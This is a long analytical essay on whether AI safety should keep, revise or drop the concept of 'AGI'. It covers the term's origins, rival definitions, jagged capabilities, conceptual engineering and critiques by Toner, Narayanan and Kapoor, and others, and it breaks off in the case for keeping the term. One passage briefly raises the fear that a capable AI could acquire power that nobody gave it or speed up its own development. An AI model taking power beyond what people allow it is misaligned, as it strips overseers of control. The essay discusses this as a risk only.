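# Should AI Safety Keep the Concept of AGI or Replace It?

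## What "AGI" has meant and how a concept can be changed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a name for AI with broad ability at or above human level. People who use the term differ on which tasks count, which humans set the standard and how well a machine has to perform. At first, only a few researchers on the edge of the field used it. Today several of the largest AI companies describe AGI as their goal, governments refer to it in policy documents, and much writing on AI risk concerns what would happen if someone built it.

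People who work on those risks disagree about whether the concept still helps them. Some would drop it, while others would keep it despite its looseness because they think nothing else names what they worry about. Still others would define it more precisely or replace it with measurable thresholds for specific abilities, such as doing AI research without human help. OpenAI made the question more urgent on September 3, 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra and suggested that the model may represent AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Two weeks later, the science journalist George Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago, but that today's systems still lack faculties that other definitions require.

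### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud warned that factories able to copy themselves and run without people would let a country multiply its arsenal within days. Rivals of roughly equal strength would feel pressure to start building first, and perhaps to strike first. He thought advanced AI could produce the same instability with or without nanotechnology, so he defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds the human brain in speed and complexity, acquires general knowledge and reasons with it, and can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. He cared whether such systems could replace people, not whether they were conscious or resembled a brain inside. He believed human limits had held back past arms races, because people tire, make mistakes and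 resist orders to fight senseless wars.

The term was later coined again independently. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. "Real AI" seemed too provocative. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, but it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used the phrase differently in a debate about whether machines could have minds. The book came out in 2005, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

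Goertzel's circle used "AGI" to mark a contrast with "narrow" AI, meaning systems that do one thing. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, traces the term's popularity to computer scientists who felt that projects like the chess program Deep Blue had drawn the field away from its original aim of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard the contrast as a pejorative one that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time. Goertzel had doubts about the word "general", since every real intelligence is better at some kinds of problem than others. But he liked its echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*,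 an introduction to the research field, also names the g factor as the concept's inspiration.

OpenAI's 2018 charter gave the most widely quoted definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The standard of comparison had moved from the human brain to the labor market. Mitchell notes that common definitions later dropped physical tasks, once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, and AGI came to mean the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean artificial superintelligence or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious.

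### Six definitions side by side

The table shows how the definitions differ. Gubrud's and OpenAI's appear above. The newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)*, on jasmi.news, quotes Goertzel's early definition and one by François Chollet, an AI researcher who equates a system's intelligence with how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what it already knows. Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a scale of levels in 2023. The last definition comes from *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, by the evaluation group METR.

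| Definition | Which tasks | Physical work | Human standard | Performance or learning | One system or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Nearly any industrial or military task that needs human intelligence | Included, with the AI in the role of the brain | The human brain | Both | Unclear |
| Goertzel, 2000s | A variety of complex problems | Left open | None | Learning, plus self-understanding and self-control | One |
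| OpenAI, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Left open | "Humans", at no stated level | Performance, with high autonomy | Left open |
| Chollet, 2019 | Any chosen range of tasks | Left open | None | Learning | One |
| Google DeepMind, 2023 | A wide range | Excluded | A ladder from unskilled people to better than every skilled person | Performance, including at learning new skills | One |
| METR | The vast majority of work, including projects that last months | Excluded | Experts | Performance | Left open |

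A system that outperforms people at "most" work, as OpenAI's charter requires, may still be useless at a large minority of it. The size of that minority depends on whether one counts occupations, hours or wages, and the charter does not specify which. The charter also uses the plural "systems", so on a literal reading, a thousand specialized programs that together covered most jobs would qualify, although none of them would be general in the sense Goertzel's circle had in mind. DeepMind's scheme rules this out because it grades each system separately and first classes it as narrow or general.

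When a system counts as AGI depends heavily on the human standard used. Under DeepMind's levels, the chatbots of 2023 already counted as "Emerging AGI" because they matched or slightly beat an unskilled person across many tasks. Under METR's definition, a system has to work at expert level for months at a stretch. Both are reasonable readings of "human-level".

Chollet's definition departs furthest from the rest. He argues that a machine can automate ordinary tasks by memorizing them, so a high score shows little about how it would handle an unfamiliar problem. Mitchell makes a related complaint about giving machines the bar exam, because a human who passes can probably do many other things lawyers do, while a machine with the same score may not be able to. Someone who defines AGI by performance can answer that an employer or an attacker cares only whether the task gets done.

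A few definitions leave out ability. METR lists two, $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10 percent a year. These are easy to check, but they depend on prices, competitors and regulation as well as on the model, so the same model could meet the definition in one market and not in another.

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that choices like these are about values as much as technology. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Defining AGI by economically valuable work treats other work as mattering less. They find DeepMind's exclusion of physical tasks especially puzzling, because such tasks seem no harder to test than mental ones. Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", for example, concretely requires a machine to enter an ordinary home and make a pot of coffee. Their argument shows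 that no definition is neutral, but one definition could still serve a particular purpose better than another, and most of the dispute in AI safety is about purposes.

### Jaggedness

For decades these differences looked unimportant, because people expected a machine that met one definition to meet the others soon after. Human experience encouraged this expectation, since people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, though psychologists still argue over the g factor proposed to explain this. If machines followed the same pattern, a program that outperformed office workers would also learn quickly, cope with novelty and plan ahead, and it would matter little which definition it met first.

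AI has developed unevenly instead. Researchers use the term "jaggedness" to mean that a system may be much better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, with no gradual transition between the two. The jasmi.news essay gives the well-known example that AI discovered new proteins before it could count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Moravec's paradox is an older version of this observation, from 1988, that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and the reverse. Gubrud partly expected this too. Right after defining AGI by comparison with the brain, he remarked that real systems would probably resemble people only roughly and would bypass human equivalence along the way.

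A jagged AI can meet some definitions of AGI but not others, because each definition reduces a long list of abilities to a single yes or no in a different way. Suppose an economy has ten equally common kinds of work, and an AI is far better than experts at seven of them and worse than a novice at three. It meets a definition that requires outperforming humans at most kinds of work, but not one that requires matching them at every kind. If the three weak kinds earn 60 percent of all wages, it also fails a definition that requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, measured by wages. Further gains at the seven strong kinds would change none of these results. An AI that improved evenly would meet all three definitions at about the same time, whereas a jagged one might meet them years apart.

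In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced that AGI had arrived, arguing that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should learn and reason much better than people do after reading far less than the entire internet. Goertzel finds that Astra speeds up his work but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it still lacks a creative spark.

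Particular gaps in models' abilities tend to close, as the "strawberry" failure has. But closing one gap does not make a model's abilities even overall, and new models can have new gaps. A single date for the arrival of AGI makes sense only after someone has picked a definition.

### Conceptual engineering

Philosophers call the work of deciding what to do with a troublesome concept "conceptual engineering". Herman Cappelen and David Plunkett describe it in their introduction to Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*. On Cappelen's account, one assesses a concept, proposes an improvement, and then tries to bring the improvement into use. The assessment can find that a concept leads people into bad reasoning, holds back a science, does moral or political harm, or has no coherent meaning. A critic of "AGI" should say which fault it has, since the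 remedies differ.

Someone who finds a fault in a concept has four basic options: live with the fault, revise the concept, replace it for certain purposes, or abandon it. Cappelen has defended abandonment in later work.

Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. The standard everyday example, which comes from him, is "fish." In older speech the word meant more or less any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists constructed a narrower concept, which Carnap called *Piscis*, that covers cold-blooded vertebrates that keep their gills for life. The new concept was more fruitful because zoologists could state many more general truths about *Piscis* than about everything that swims, though the old usage had not been false. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap asked that a good explication have some similarity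 to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Exactness alone is not enough. "Water-dwelling animals heavier than three kilograms" is an exact concept, but it is of no use to zoologists. Any precise definition of AGI, including the measurement schemes that researchers have proposed for it, could be exact and useless in the same way.

The later history of "fish" also shows that the options can coexist in one language, with different groups choosing differently. Cooks and fishmongers still say "shellfish" without causing problems. Ordinary speakers revised their concept and no longer count whales as fish. Biologists who classify animals strictly by descent have abandoned fish as a formal group, because land vertebrates, including humans, descend from fish.

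Getting people to adopt a new concept is a separate difficulty, called the implementation problem. Cappelen doubts that anyone has much control over what words come to mean. Zoologists could spread a new concept through their journals, textbooks and students, but AI has no body that could settle a term's meaning for companies, journalists and legislators alike.

### Changing a concept or changing the subject

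The main philosophical objection to conceptual engineering is that changing a concept only changes the subject. Peter Strawson raised this objection against Carnap in 1963. He thought that offering a scientific substitute to someone puzzled by an everyday concept was like handing a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart. Cappelen and Plunkett put the worry more simply. Replacing "cow" with "fox" doesn't improve on "cow", because you are now talking about foxes. The issue is what philosophers call topic continuity, or whether people are still discussing the same subject after the change.

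Their harder case is free will. Suppose philosophers have argued for centuries over whether free will is compatible with determinism, and someone then introduces an improved concept of free will. Someone who answers yes using the old concept and someone who answers no using the new one will appear to disagree, but their dispute may be only verbal, because they use "free will" in different senses.

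One common reply is that a topic is broader than any exact definition of it. People kept studying the same topic, fish, while their views about whales changed, because the concept still served much the same purpose. On this view, revising "AGI" keeps the topic as long as the new concept serves the purpose people relied on the old one for. Others accept that the subject changes and ask whether the new one is better to discuss. People who propose replacing AGI with specific capability thresholds can take this second approach, but they then need to argue that the replacement loses nothing important.

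David Chalmers has suggested testing whether a dispute is verbal by banning the contested word and seeing what disagreement remains. If we drop the word "AGI", Agüera y Arcas holds that people can ask today's models to do an open-ended range of things, and Bach holds that the models need far too much data and computing power. Each could accept the other's claim. It would still be a real question whether mastering language gives a machine a route to every other ability, as Agüera y Arcas suspects. That question is empirical, so defining "AGI" would not answer it.

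Topic continuity matters in practice whenever someone has made a promise that depends on what a word means. If a company pledges to act when AGI is near, and later uses "AGI" for something weaker or stronger, it has changed the pledge without rewording it.

### Three uses of the term

People use "AGI" to name a research goal, to make forecasts, and to trigger actions, especially safety measures. A concept can be good enough for one of these uses but poor for another.

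When "AGI" names a goal, it has to give people a shared direction. Vagueness does little harm and may even help, since researchers can join the effort without first agreeing on where it ends. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took roughly this view at the launch of Astra. According to a report from the briefing that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman admitted that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing" and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's own view was that it had become a marketing term. By then, OpenAI was relying on the word less in its statement of purpose. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) contrasts the 2018 charter with new principles from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, that focus more on the present and on who holds power.

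Forecasting requires a more precise definition. Two people who both predict AGI by 2030 are making the same prediction only if they would accept the same evidence that it had arrived. Some forecasters have replaced the term for this reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has surveyed experts about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, preferred "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could be transformative in this sense while lacking many human abilities, so forecasts of transformative AI and high-level machine intelligence are not interchangeable.

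A trigger has to meet an even stricter standard. The people bound by it must be able to tell that its condition holds in time to act, even when some of them would profit from denying it. For example, OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project with good values, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". That is a forecast about AGI, so nobody could apply it without first deciding what would count as success.

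A similar question affected how OpenAI and Microsoft divided revenue. Under terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025, the two companies would share revenue until a panel of independent experts verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. The panel still needed a standard to judge by. Willison (2026), who traced the clause through successive agreements, found the contractual definition still in force in February 2026. In April the companies dropped it and agreed that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030, regardless of what its models could do by then. A calendar date was an adequate substitute for dividing revenue, but it would be a poor one for safety measures because the danger depends on what the models can do. For this reason, many developers now tie their safeguards to thresholds for particular capabilities.

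## The case for dropping the term

OpenAI and Microsoft gave up "AGI" for one purpose, dividing revenue. Some researchers think people should give it up far more widely. *The Concept of Democracy* (Cappelen, 2023) argues for abandoning the words "democracy" and "democratic". It begins with a general account of when speakers should stop using a word, which shows what a good argument for giving up "AGI" would look like. One of its examples is Oscar Wilde. When a lawyer pressed him in court to say whether a story was blasphemous, Wilde called it disgusting and horrible, but said that "blasphemous" was not a word of his.

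People can abandon a word partially. One person can stop using it at work but not at home, and a few people can stop while everyone else keeps using it. Dropping a word also doesn't commit anyone to a view about the thing it was supposed to name. Cappelen's book argues for abandoning the word "democracy", but it doesn't defend dictatorship. Likewise, the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, wants people to talk more about how AI might transform society, and thinks they would do it better without the word "AGI".

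Cappelen gives four kinds of argument for dropping a word. The word may pick out something other than what its users want to talk about, which he calls mismatch. It may cause many verbal disputes, using it may have bad consequences, and speakers may have a better alternative. He considers the case strongest when all four apply, but he warns that none is foolproof and that a word can be defective in one setting and fine in another.

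### Mismatch

Cappelen would test for mismatch by telling speakers what a word actually covers and asking, "Is this what you want to talk about?" If they say no, they have a reason to drop the word, though other considerations may outweigh that reason.

In the extreme case, the term refers to nothing. The astronomer Le Verrier explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, which he named Vulcan. Astronomers had little use for the name once they knew that no such planet existed. In a post quoted in *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), the philosopher Shannon Vallor similarly compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought things released when they burned. She thinks a richer scientific account can explain anything the idea once explained.

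Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and argue that even humans are not general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and prominent critic of the term, is a coauthor. They say evolution made people good at what survival required, and people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player ever, but computers play far better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Goldfeder and colleagues say a useful definition of AGI must be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and they find that every prominent definition they examine fails at least one of these requirements. Most are inconsistent because they call a system general while measuring it against humans or a limited set of tasks.

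That complaint is mostly about the label. Physicists kept the word "atom", from the Greek for "uncuttable", after they learned to split atoms, because everyone knew what it referred to. Someone who learned that "AGI" covers only the kinds of task humans can do, and leaves out echolocation, would probably say that those tasks were what they wanted to discuss. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that labels matter when they name the goal of a whole field, since researchers who take humans as the model of generality may aim too low. This gives researchers a reason to choose another goal, but it gives much less reason to people who worry about AI that can do what humans do, because their concern doesn't depend on the name.

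*AGI Is an Economic Term* answers Vallor by comparing AGI to a word processor. Working with words involves many separate abilities, which no scientist would treat as a single ability. People still know what a word processor is, because it took over enough office tasks to change what secretaries did. AGI could be a product in the same sense, a machine that can do enough intellectual work that people use it instead of hiring someone.

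Togelius tries to define AGI and concludes that nobody can. He starts with the suggestion that AGI can do "everything". If that means every possible problem, the "No Free Lunch" theorem rules it out, since no single method works best on all problems. If it means the kinds of thinking humans do, someone has to decide whether tying shoelaces or being a good friend counts. His most defensible definition is a system that does about 90 percent of economically important tasks, excluding physical ones, needs little instruction, and matches an average professional on speed, cost and quality.

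He then argues that even this version fails, because the list of important tasks changes whenever technology does. Monks once copied books by hand, and typesetters had a trade until desktop publishing ended it. Earlier technologies had already achieved "AGI" several times if measured against the work of their own day. Fixing the list at January 2025 would give "AGI" a different meaning the following year, while including all future tasks would mean waiting decades to find out whether a system qualified.

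Togelius dismisses the fixed list too quickly. Economists measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods that they update from time to time, and nobody concludes that inflation can't be defined. A forecast about 90 percent of the tasks that mattered in January 2025 would be clear. But he does show that a workable definition needs a date and a list, and that it describes something much more modest than the epochal event people usually mean by "AGI".

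### A milestone with no turning point

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that the term would fail even if everyone agreed on a definition. They wrote after OpenAI released o3, which some commentators called AGI. In their view, no level of capability brings a sudden change in what AI does to the world, so a company that declared AGI would give businesses, policymakers and safety researchers no new reason to act.

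Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists could see when they had reached their goal, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and reaching it had immediate effects. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have neither a clear arrival nor immediate effects, though many people expect both. Electricity and computing took decades to change the economy, because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganize. The Industrial Revolution mattered because growth lasted so long, even though it averaged less than 3 percent a year.

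In discussing catastrophic risk, they distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks people set it, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. In their view, a system's power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do, so greater capability alone never takes control away from humans. This is the most disputable step in the argument because it assumes that people will keep deciding how much power AI has. Many people fear AGI because they expect a sufficiently capable system to acquire power that nobody gave it.

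Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that definitions of AGI keep failing because people care about what it would do to the world, but a developer can only check properties of the machine. A definition based on effects, such as OpenAI's, describes society as much as the AI. Whether an AI can outperform medical researchers, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. A definition based on inner workings, such as real understanding, relies on something researchers can't readily observe. A definition based on test scores encourages developers to build systems that pass the tests without being useful elsewhere.

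People who say "AGI" want to talk about a turning point, but any definition they can check describes only a set of abilities. In Cappelen's terms, this would be a mismatch that no better definition could fix. Sam Altman had already moved some way toward this view in 2024, when, according to Scientific American, he told an interviewer that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 came close to the kind of declaration Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer had a contractual trigger, according to the report that Siegler quotes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, noted that the US review of the model was voluntary and that Europe had no check before release. The announcement obliged nobody to act because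 lawyers had removed the contractual trigger and legislators had never created a legal one, so the episode can't show whether a system like Astra ought to prompt a response.

Even if AI advances without a sudden jump, AGI could still serve as a warning mark, just as a town can mark the level at which people should leave when a river rises gradually. To reject AGI as such a mark, Narayanan and Kapoor have to show that it sits at the wrong level or measures the wrong thing. They come closest when they discuss self-improvement. They concede that a system that sped up its own development without limit could bring abrupt changes, and they favor early warning systems for it. But they add that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, because a system could meet them and still be far from improving itself, or the reverse. Someone who expects broad human-level ability to lead quickly to self-improvement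 will still think AGI is close to a turning point.

### Verbal disputes

Cappelen's second argument is that people should stop using a word if it keeps making them argue when they don't really disagree. Such disputes waste effort and can prevent people from acting together. He thinks the problem can't be fixed when writers define a word in many ways, regularly forget that they have done so, and leave behind a mass of published text containing all the old uses, which a new definition can't change.

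"AGI" fits this description well. OpenAI alone has published two definitions, one in its charter and another that describes AGI as generally smarter than humans. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a definition or a test when they said in September that AGI was here. Journalists supplied a definition instead. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported the launch using the one from OpenAI's charter.

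Still, people can use a word differently and also disagree about the facts. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* describes a test, the method of elimination, that can distinguish these disputes from purely verbal ones. The two people stop using the contested word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about that is part of their original dispute. Roughly, a sentence is part of that dispute if agreeing on it would lead them, if they were reasonable, to agree on the original one. If they find such a sentence, their dispute was at least partly about the facts; otherwise, it was verbal. Chalmers allows an exception for words so basic that no other words can express what is at stake, as "good" might be. "AGI" isn't one of them, since every definition spells it out in other terms.

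Suppose that in September 2026 Ana says AGI is here and Ben says it is ten years off. Ana cites Astra's results as listed by AGI Society: 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. Ben replies that Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, which doesn't use software adapted to OpenAI's models, and only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. Each accepts the other's figures, but they still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

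Now bar "AGI", "human-level" and "general intelligence", and ask both of them about some plainer sentences.

| Sentence | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Astra can attempt an open-ended range of tasks at a computer. | True | True |
| Astra could replace an experienced accountant for a year without supervision. | False | False |
| Some AI will be able to do that by 2028. | True | False |

Ana and Ben agree about what Astra can do. They disagree about 2028, but that is separate from their dispute over whether AGI has arrived. If Ben persuaded Ana that no AI would replace the accountant before 2036, she would still say that AGI is here, because her claim was not about replacing accountants. Their dispute was therefore only about what the term means, and it distracted them from a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

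Chalmers also suggests giving each sense its own label. AGI-1 could mean software that can attempt an open-ended range of computer tasks, and AGI-2 software that can replace an experienced professional for a year. Ana and Ben agree that AGI-1 exists and AGI-2 doesn't. They can then discuss how long that will remain true and which of the two needs stronger safeguards.

The test can't show that every dispute about AGI is empty, because whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it. If Ben thought that Astra only recombined memorized answers, Ana thought that it reasoned through new problems, and each would change sides on AGI if they turned out to be wrong about this, their dispute would be factual.

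Dropping the term makes one public quarrel much less heated. In December 2025, Yann LeCun said there was no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing it with universal intelligence, and that the human brain could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Without the word "general", their views are closer than they sound. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. Goldfeder and colleagues, LeCun among them, say their case would stand even if brains had the theoretical power Hassabis describes, because real people have limited time and memory. The two men also disagree less than one might expect about today's technology. LeCun thinks language models alone won't lead to humanlike intelligence,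 and Hassabis said AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, according to Fortune (2026).

A merely verbal agreement may harm safety more than a verbal dispute. Suppose two companies promise to slow down before they reach AGI, but one means AGI-1 and the other means AGI-2. Because they seem to agree, they don't discover the difference until only one of them slows down.

### Toner's fuzzy cloud

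People have defined AGI in different ways for two decades, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain why the word would cause more trouble now. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, explains it by describing AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas instead of one definite point.

The vagueness of "AGI" mattered little while such systems were a distant prospect. When researchers took up the term in the early 2000s, they used it to direct attention away from narrow AI and toward far more capable and flexible systems. People could agree on that general direction even if they had different systems in mind, so nobody needed to know exactly which ones the term covered.

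Toner argues that because AI capabilities are jagged, with systems strong at some tasks and weak at others, today's systems are past some people's definitions of AGI and well short of others. The term no longer gives people a shared way to refer to future AI, since one person can use it for systems that already exist and another for systems that are still far off.

Toner thinks the term "AGI" may have stopped being useful as early as 2022. The original ChatGPT was below human level in most ways, but it was clearly general in a sense that earlier AI was not. People kept the term "AGI" and coined "general-purpose artificial intelligence" for what they treated as something different. Serious people then announced in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away. Observers looking at the same systems disagree, which challenges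 the expectation that people would know AGI when they saw it.

She calls the term "actively anti-helpful" because people can now use "AGI" without noticing that they mean importantly different things. In her example, three people think they are discussing the same thing, but one means OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilization without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a human brain. She accepts vagueness in other terms, such as "love" and "justice", which are still useful, and "AGI-pilled", slang for expecting AI to become extremely powerful soon.

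Toner expects that in ten years, talk of "reaching AGI" will sound misguided. Her comparison of AGI to a cloud also allows for another outcome, in which AI comes out the far side. If AI meets even the most demanding definitions of ability, "AGI has arrived" will be true in nearly every sense, and only people who require consciousness will still object. The confusion would then have been temporary, but it would have lasted through the years when governments and companies most needed a clear term to decide what to do about increasingly capable systems.

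### Bad consequences

A critic who argues from consequences has to show that using the term does harm and that dropping it would reduce the harm. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed attempt in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, where they describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" describes several traps in setting research goals that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which a shared word makes people believe they share a goal. Another is "supercharging bad science", in which researchers leave a concept so vague that they can present almost any result as progress toward it, and nobody can say what result would have counted against them. Researchers also presume neutrality when they treat a choice of goal as purely technical although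 it involves political and ethical judgments. In a "goal lottery", a field adopts a goal with little merit because of money, circumstance or luck. For example, researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks because high scores bring prestige and funding, even when the scores are weak evidence of how a model performs in real use.

"Generality debt" resembles the technical debt that programmers build up when they put off necessary work. A team that promises a system for everything can postpone deciding what the system is for, and therefore how to test it. The last trap, normalized exclusion, is the habit of leaving affected communities and other disciplines out of decisions about what AI research should aim for. According to the paper, the pursuit of AGI makes this worse, partly because it depends on enormous computing power that only a few companies can afford.

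"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" recommends that researchers state their goals in highly specific terms, pursue many goals by many routes instead of a single overarching one, and include more communities and disciplines in choosing them. The paper concedes that a better definition of AGI might avoid the traps it describes. But it argues that people usually want AGI as a goal because it promises to unify the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. It also argues that "intelligence" and "generality" carry so much cultural weight that even a careful definition would feed hype. If the field must have one overall goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, so it fits poorly with the paper's own call for specificity.

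The authors acknowledge that nearly all the traps existed before AGI became fashionable and affect research that never mentions it. They say only that talk of AGI makes the traps worse, and they don't measure by how much. They also object only to AGI as a goal, so a field could stop aiming at it while safety researchers kept using the term to describe what some companies are trying to build.

Hanna and Bender (2025) make a more political case against the term in *The Myth of AGI*. They argue that it is vague enough to be used to promise almost anything, and that technology executives use it to attract public money and escape accountability. They cite former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who by their account argued that people needn't worry about AI's climate emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also say that promises of AGI helped motivate a proposed ten-year ban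 on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later rejected. Melanie Mitchell (2024) likewise observed in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that the biggest technology companies and entire governments were making important decisions based on what they thought AGI would entail.

It is harder to show that the word "AGI" itself is to blame. Hanna and Bender open with the investor Masayoshi Son, who promised at the launch of the Stargate data center project that AGI was coming very soon and that artificial superintelligence would follow. If nobody had coined "AGI", Son could have made the same promise using only "superintelligence".

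One of Togelius's complaints is about the word itself. "AGI" is a noun that people attach dates to, so it suggests a single thing that arrives on a particular day and divides history into before and after. That may be true, but he thinks anyone who believes it should argue for it openly instead of letting the term imply it. Dropping the term would remove the implication, so this is the clearest case of a harm that dropping it could fix.

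### Something better

In his fourth argument, Cappelen asks what speakers would say if they knew a word's faults and could no longer use it. If they could say what they meant, and say it better, they would lose nothing by dropping the word. Togelius asks people to try this whenever they are about to write "AGI". He warns that a more precise term might change their argument, often by narrowing it. He suggests they follow the example of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote about "powerful AI" and went through its possible effects one field at a time.

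Many claims about AGI can be restated without the term. Someone who says that AGI will cause mass unemployment can instead say which jobs they expect AI to do and at what cost. Toner suggests replacing "AGI" with specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research. When people mean AI far more capable than today's, she suggests saying that or using "superintelligence", which is also vague but refers to something still distant enough for a vague term to be useful. By her reasoning, "superintelligence" will also become less useful once systems get close to it, and this may have begun. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Altman thought AI was already moving past human-level AGI toward superintelligence.

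A new term can also have the same problems as the old one. Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important people do and can also take on tasks humans can't do. They prefer it partly because one can measure how fast a system learns a new task. But someone still has to choose the tasks and decide which are important, which is what people have been arguing about in debates over AGI.

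Specific terms are useful when a speaker knows which ability matters. They help less when someone fears broadly capable AI because its dangers are hard to list in advance. Defenders and critics of "AGI" disagree most about whether expressing that fear requires a single word.

### Always defective, or worn out?

The critics agree that the term should be dropped but disagree about whether the concept was ever good. Vallor, Togelius and LeCun think it was defective from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view, because they think no capability threshold would ever have marked a turning point. Toner, who writes that AGI "had a good run", thinks the concept was good but is no longer useful.

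People who say that the concept was always defective have to show that it failed even when AI was primitive. Showing that early users disagreed about the definition isn't enough, because a vague word can still be useful. The history makes their case harder. According to Musser, a small group used the term AGI for their aim of building thinking machines when most of the field considered that aim foolish. The contrast they drew between narrow and general systems turned out to describe a real change, since language models can attempt far more kinds of task than a spam filter. Togelius could answer that researchers would have built language models whether or not anyone had said "AGI", and that the contrast was a matter of degree and could be drawn without naming an end point.

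Toner can accept these successes, but she has to show that the word causes more misunderstanding now than it did when AI was far from meeting any definition of AGI. The conflicting announcements of 2025 and 2026 are good evidence that people can no longer agree whether AGI exists. Comparing what people understood by the word in, say, 2010 with what they understand now, and checking whether the differences lead them to different decisions, would give better evidence.

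The two diagnoses also have different consequences for the existing literature on AI risk. If the term has only become less useful over time, the older work can stand largely as written, because it used the term for something distant and readers could tell what it meant. If the concept was never sound, someone has to work out which abilities each of the older arguments depends on, and some of those arguments may fail.

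## The case for keeping the term

Defenders of the term "AGI" mostly agree with its critics that people now use it in conflicting ways, but they don't think this is reason enough to give it up. Some see the confusion as a sign of how far AI has come.

### Ambiguity near the destination

In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, compared progress toward AGI to a drive to the Bay Area. The destination becomes more ambiguous as the driver approaches. He argued that this ambiguity shows the driver is close, not that "the Bay Area" is an incoherent idea.

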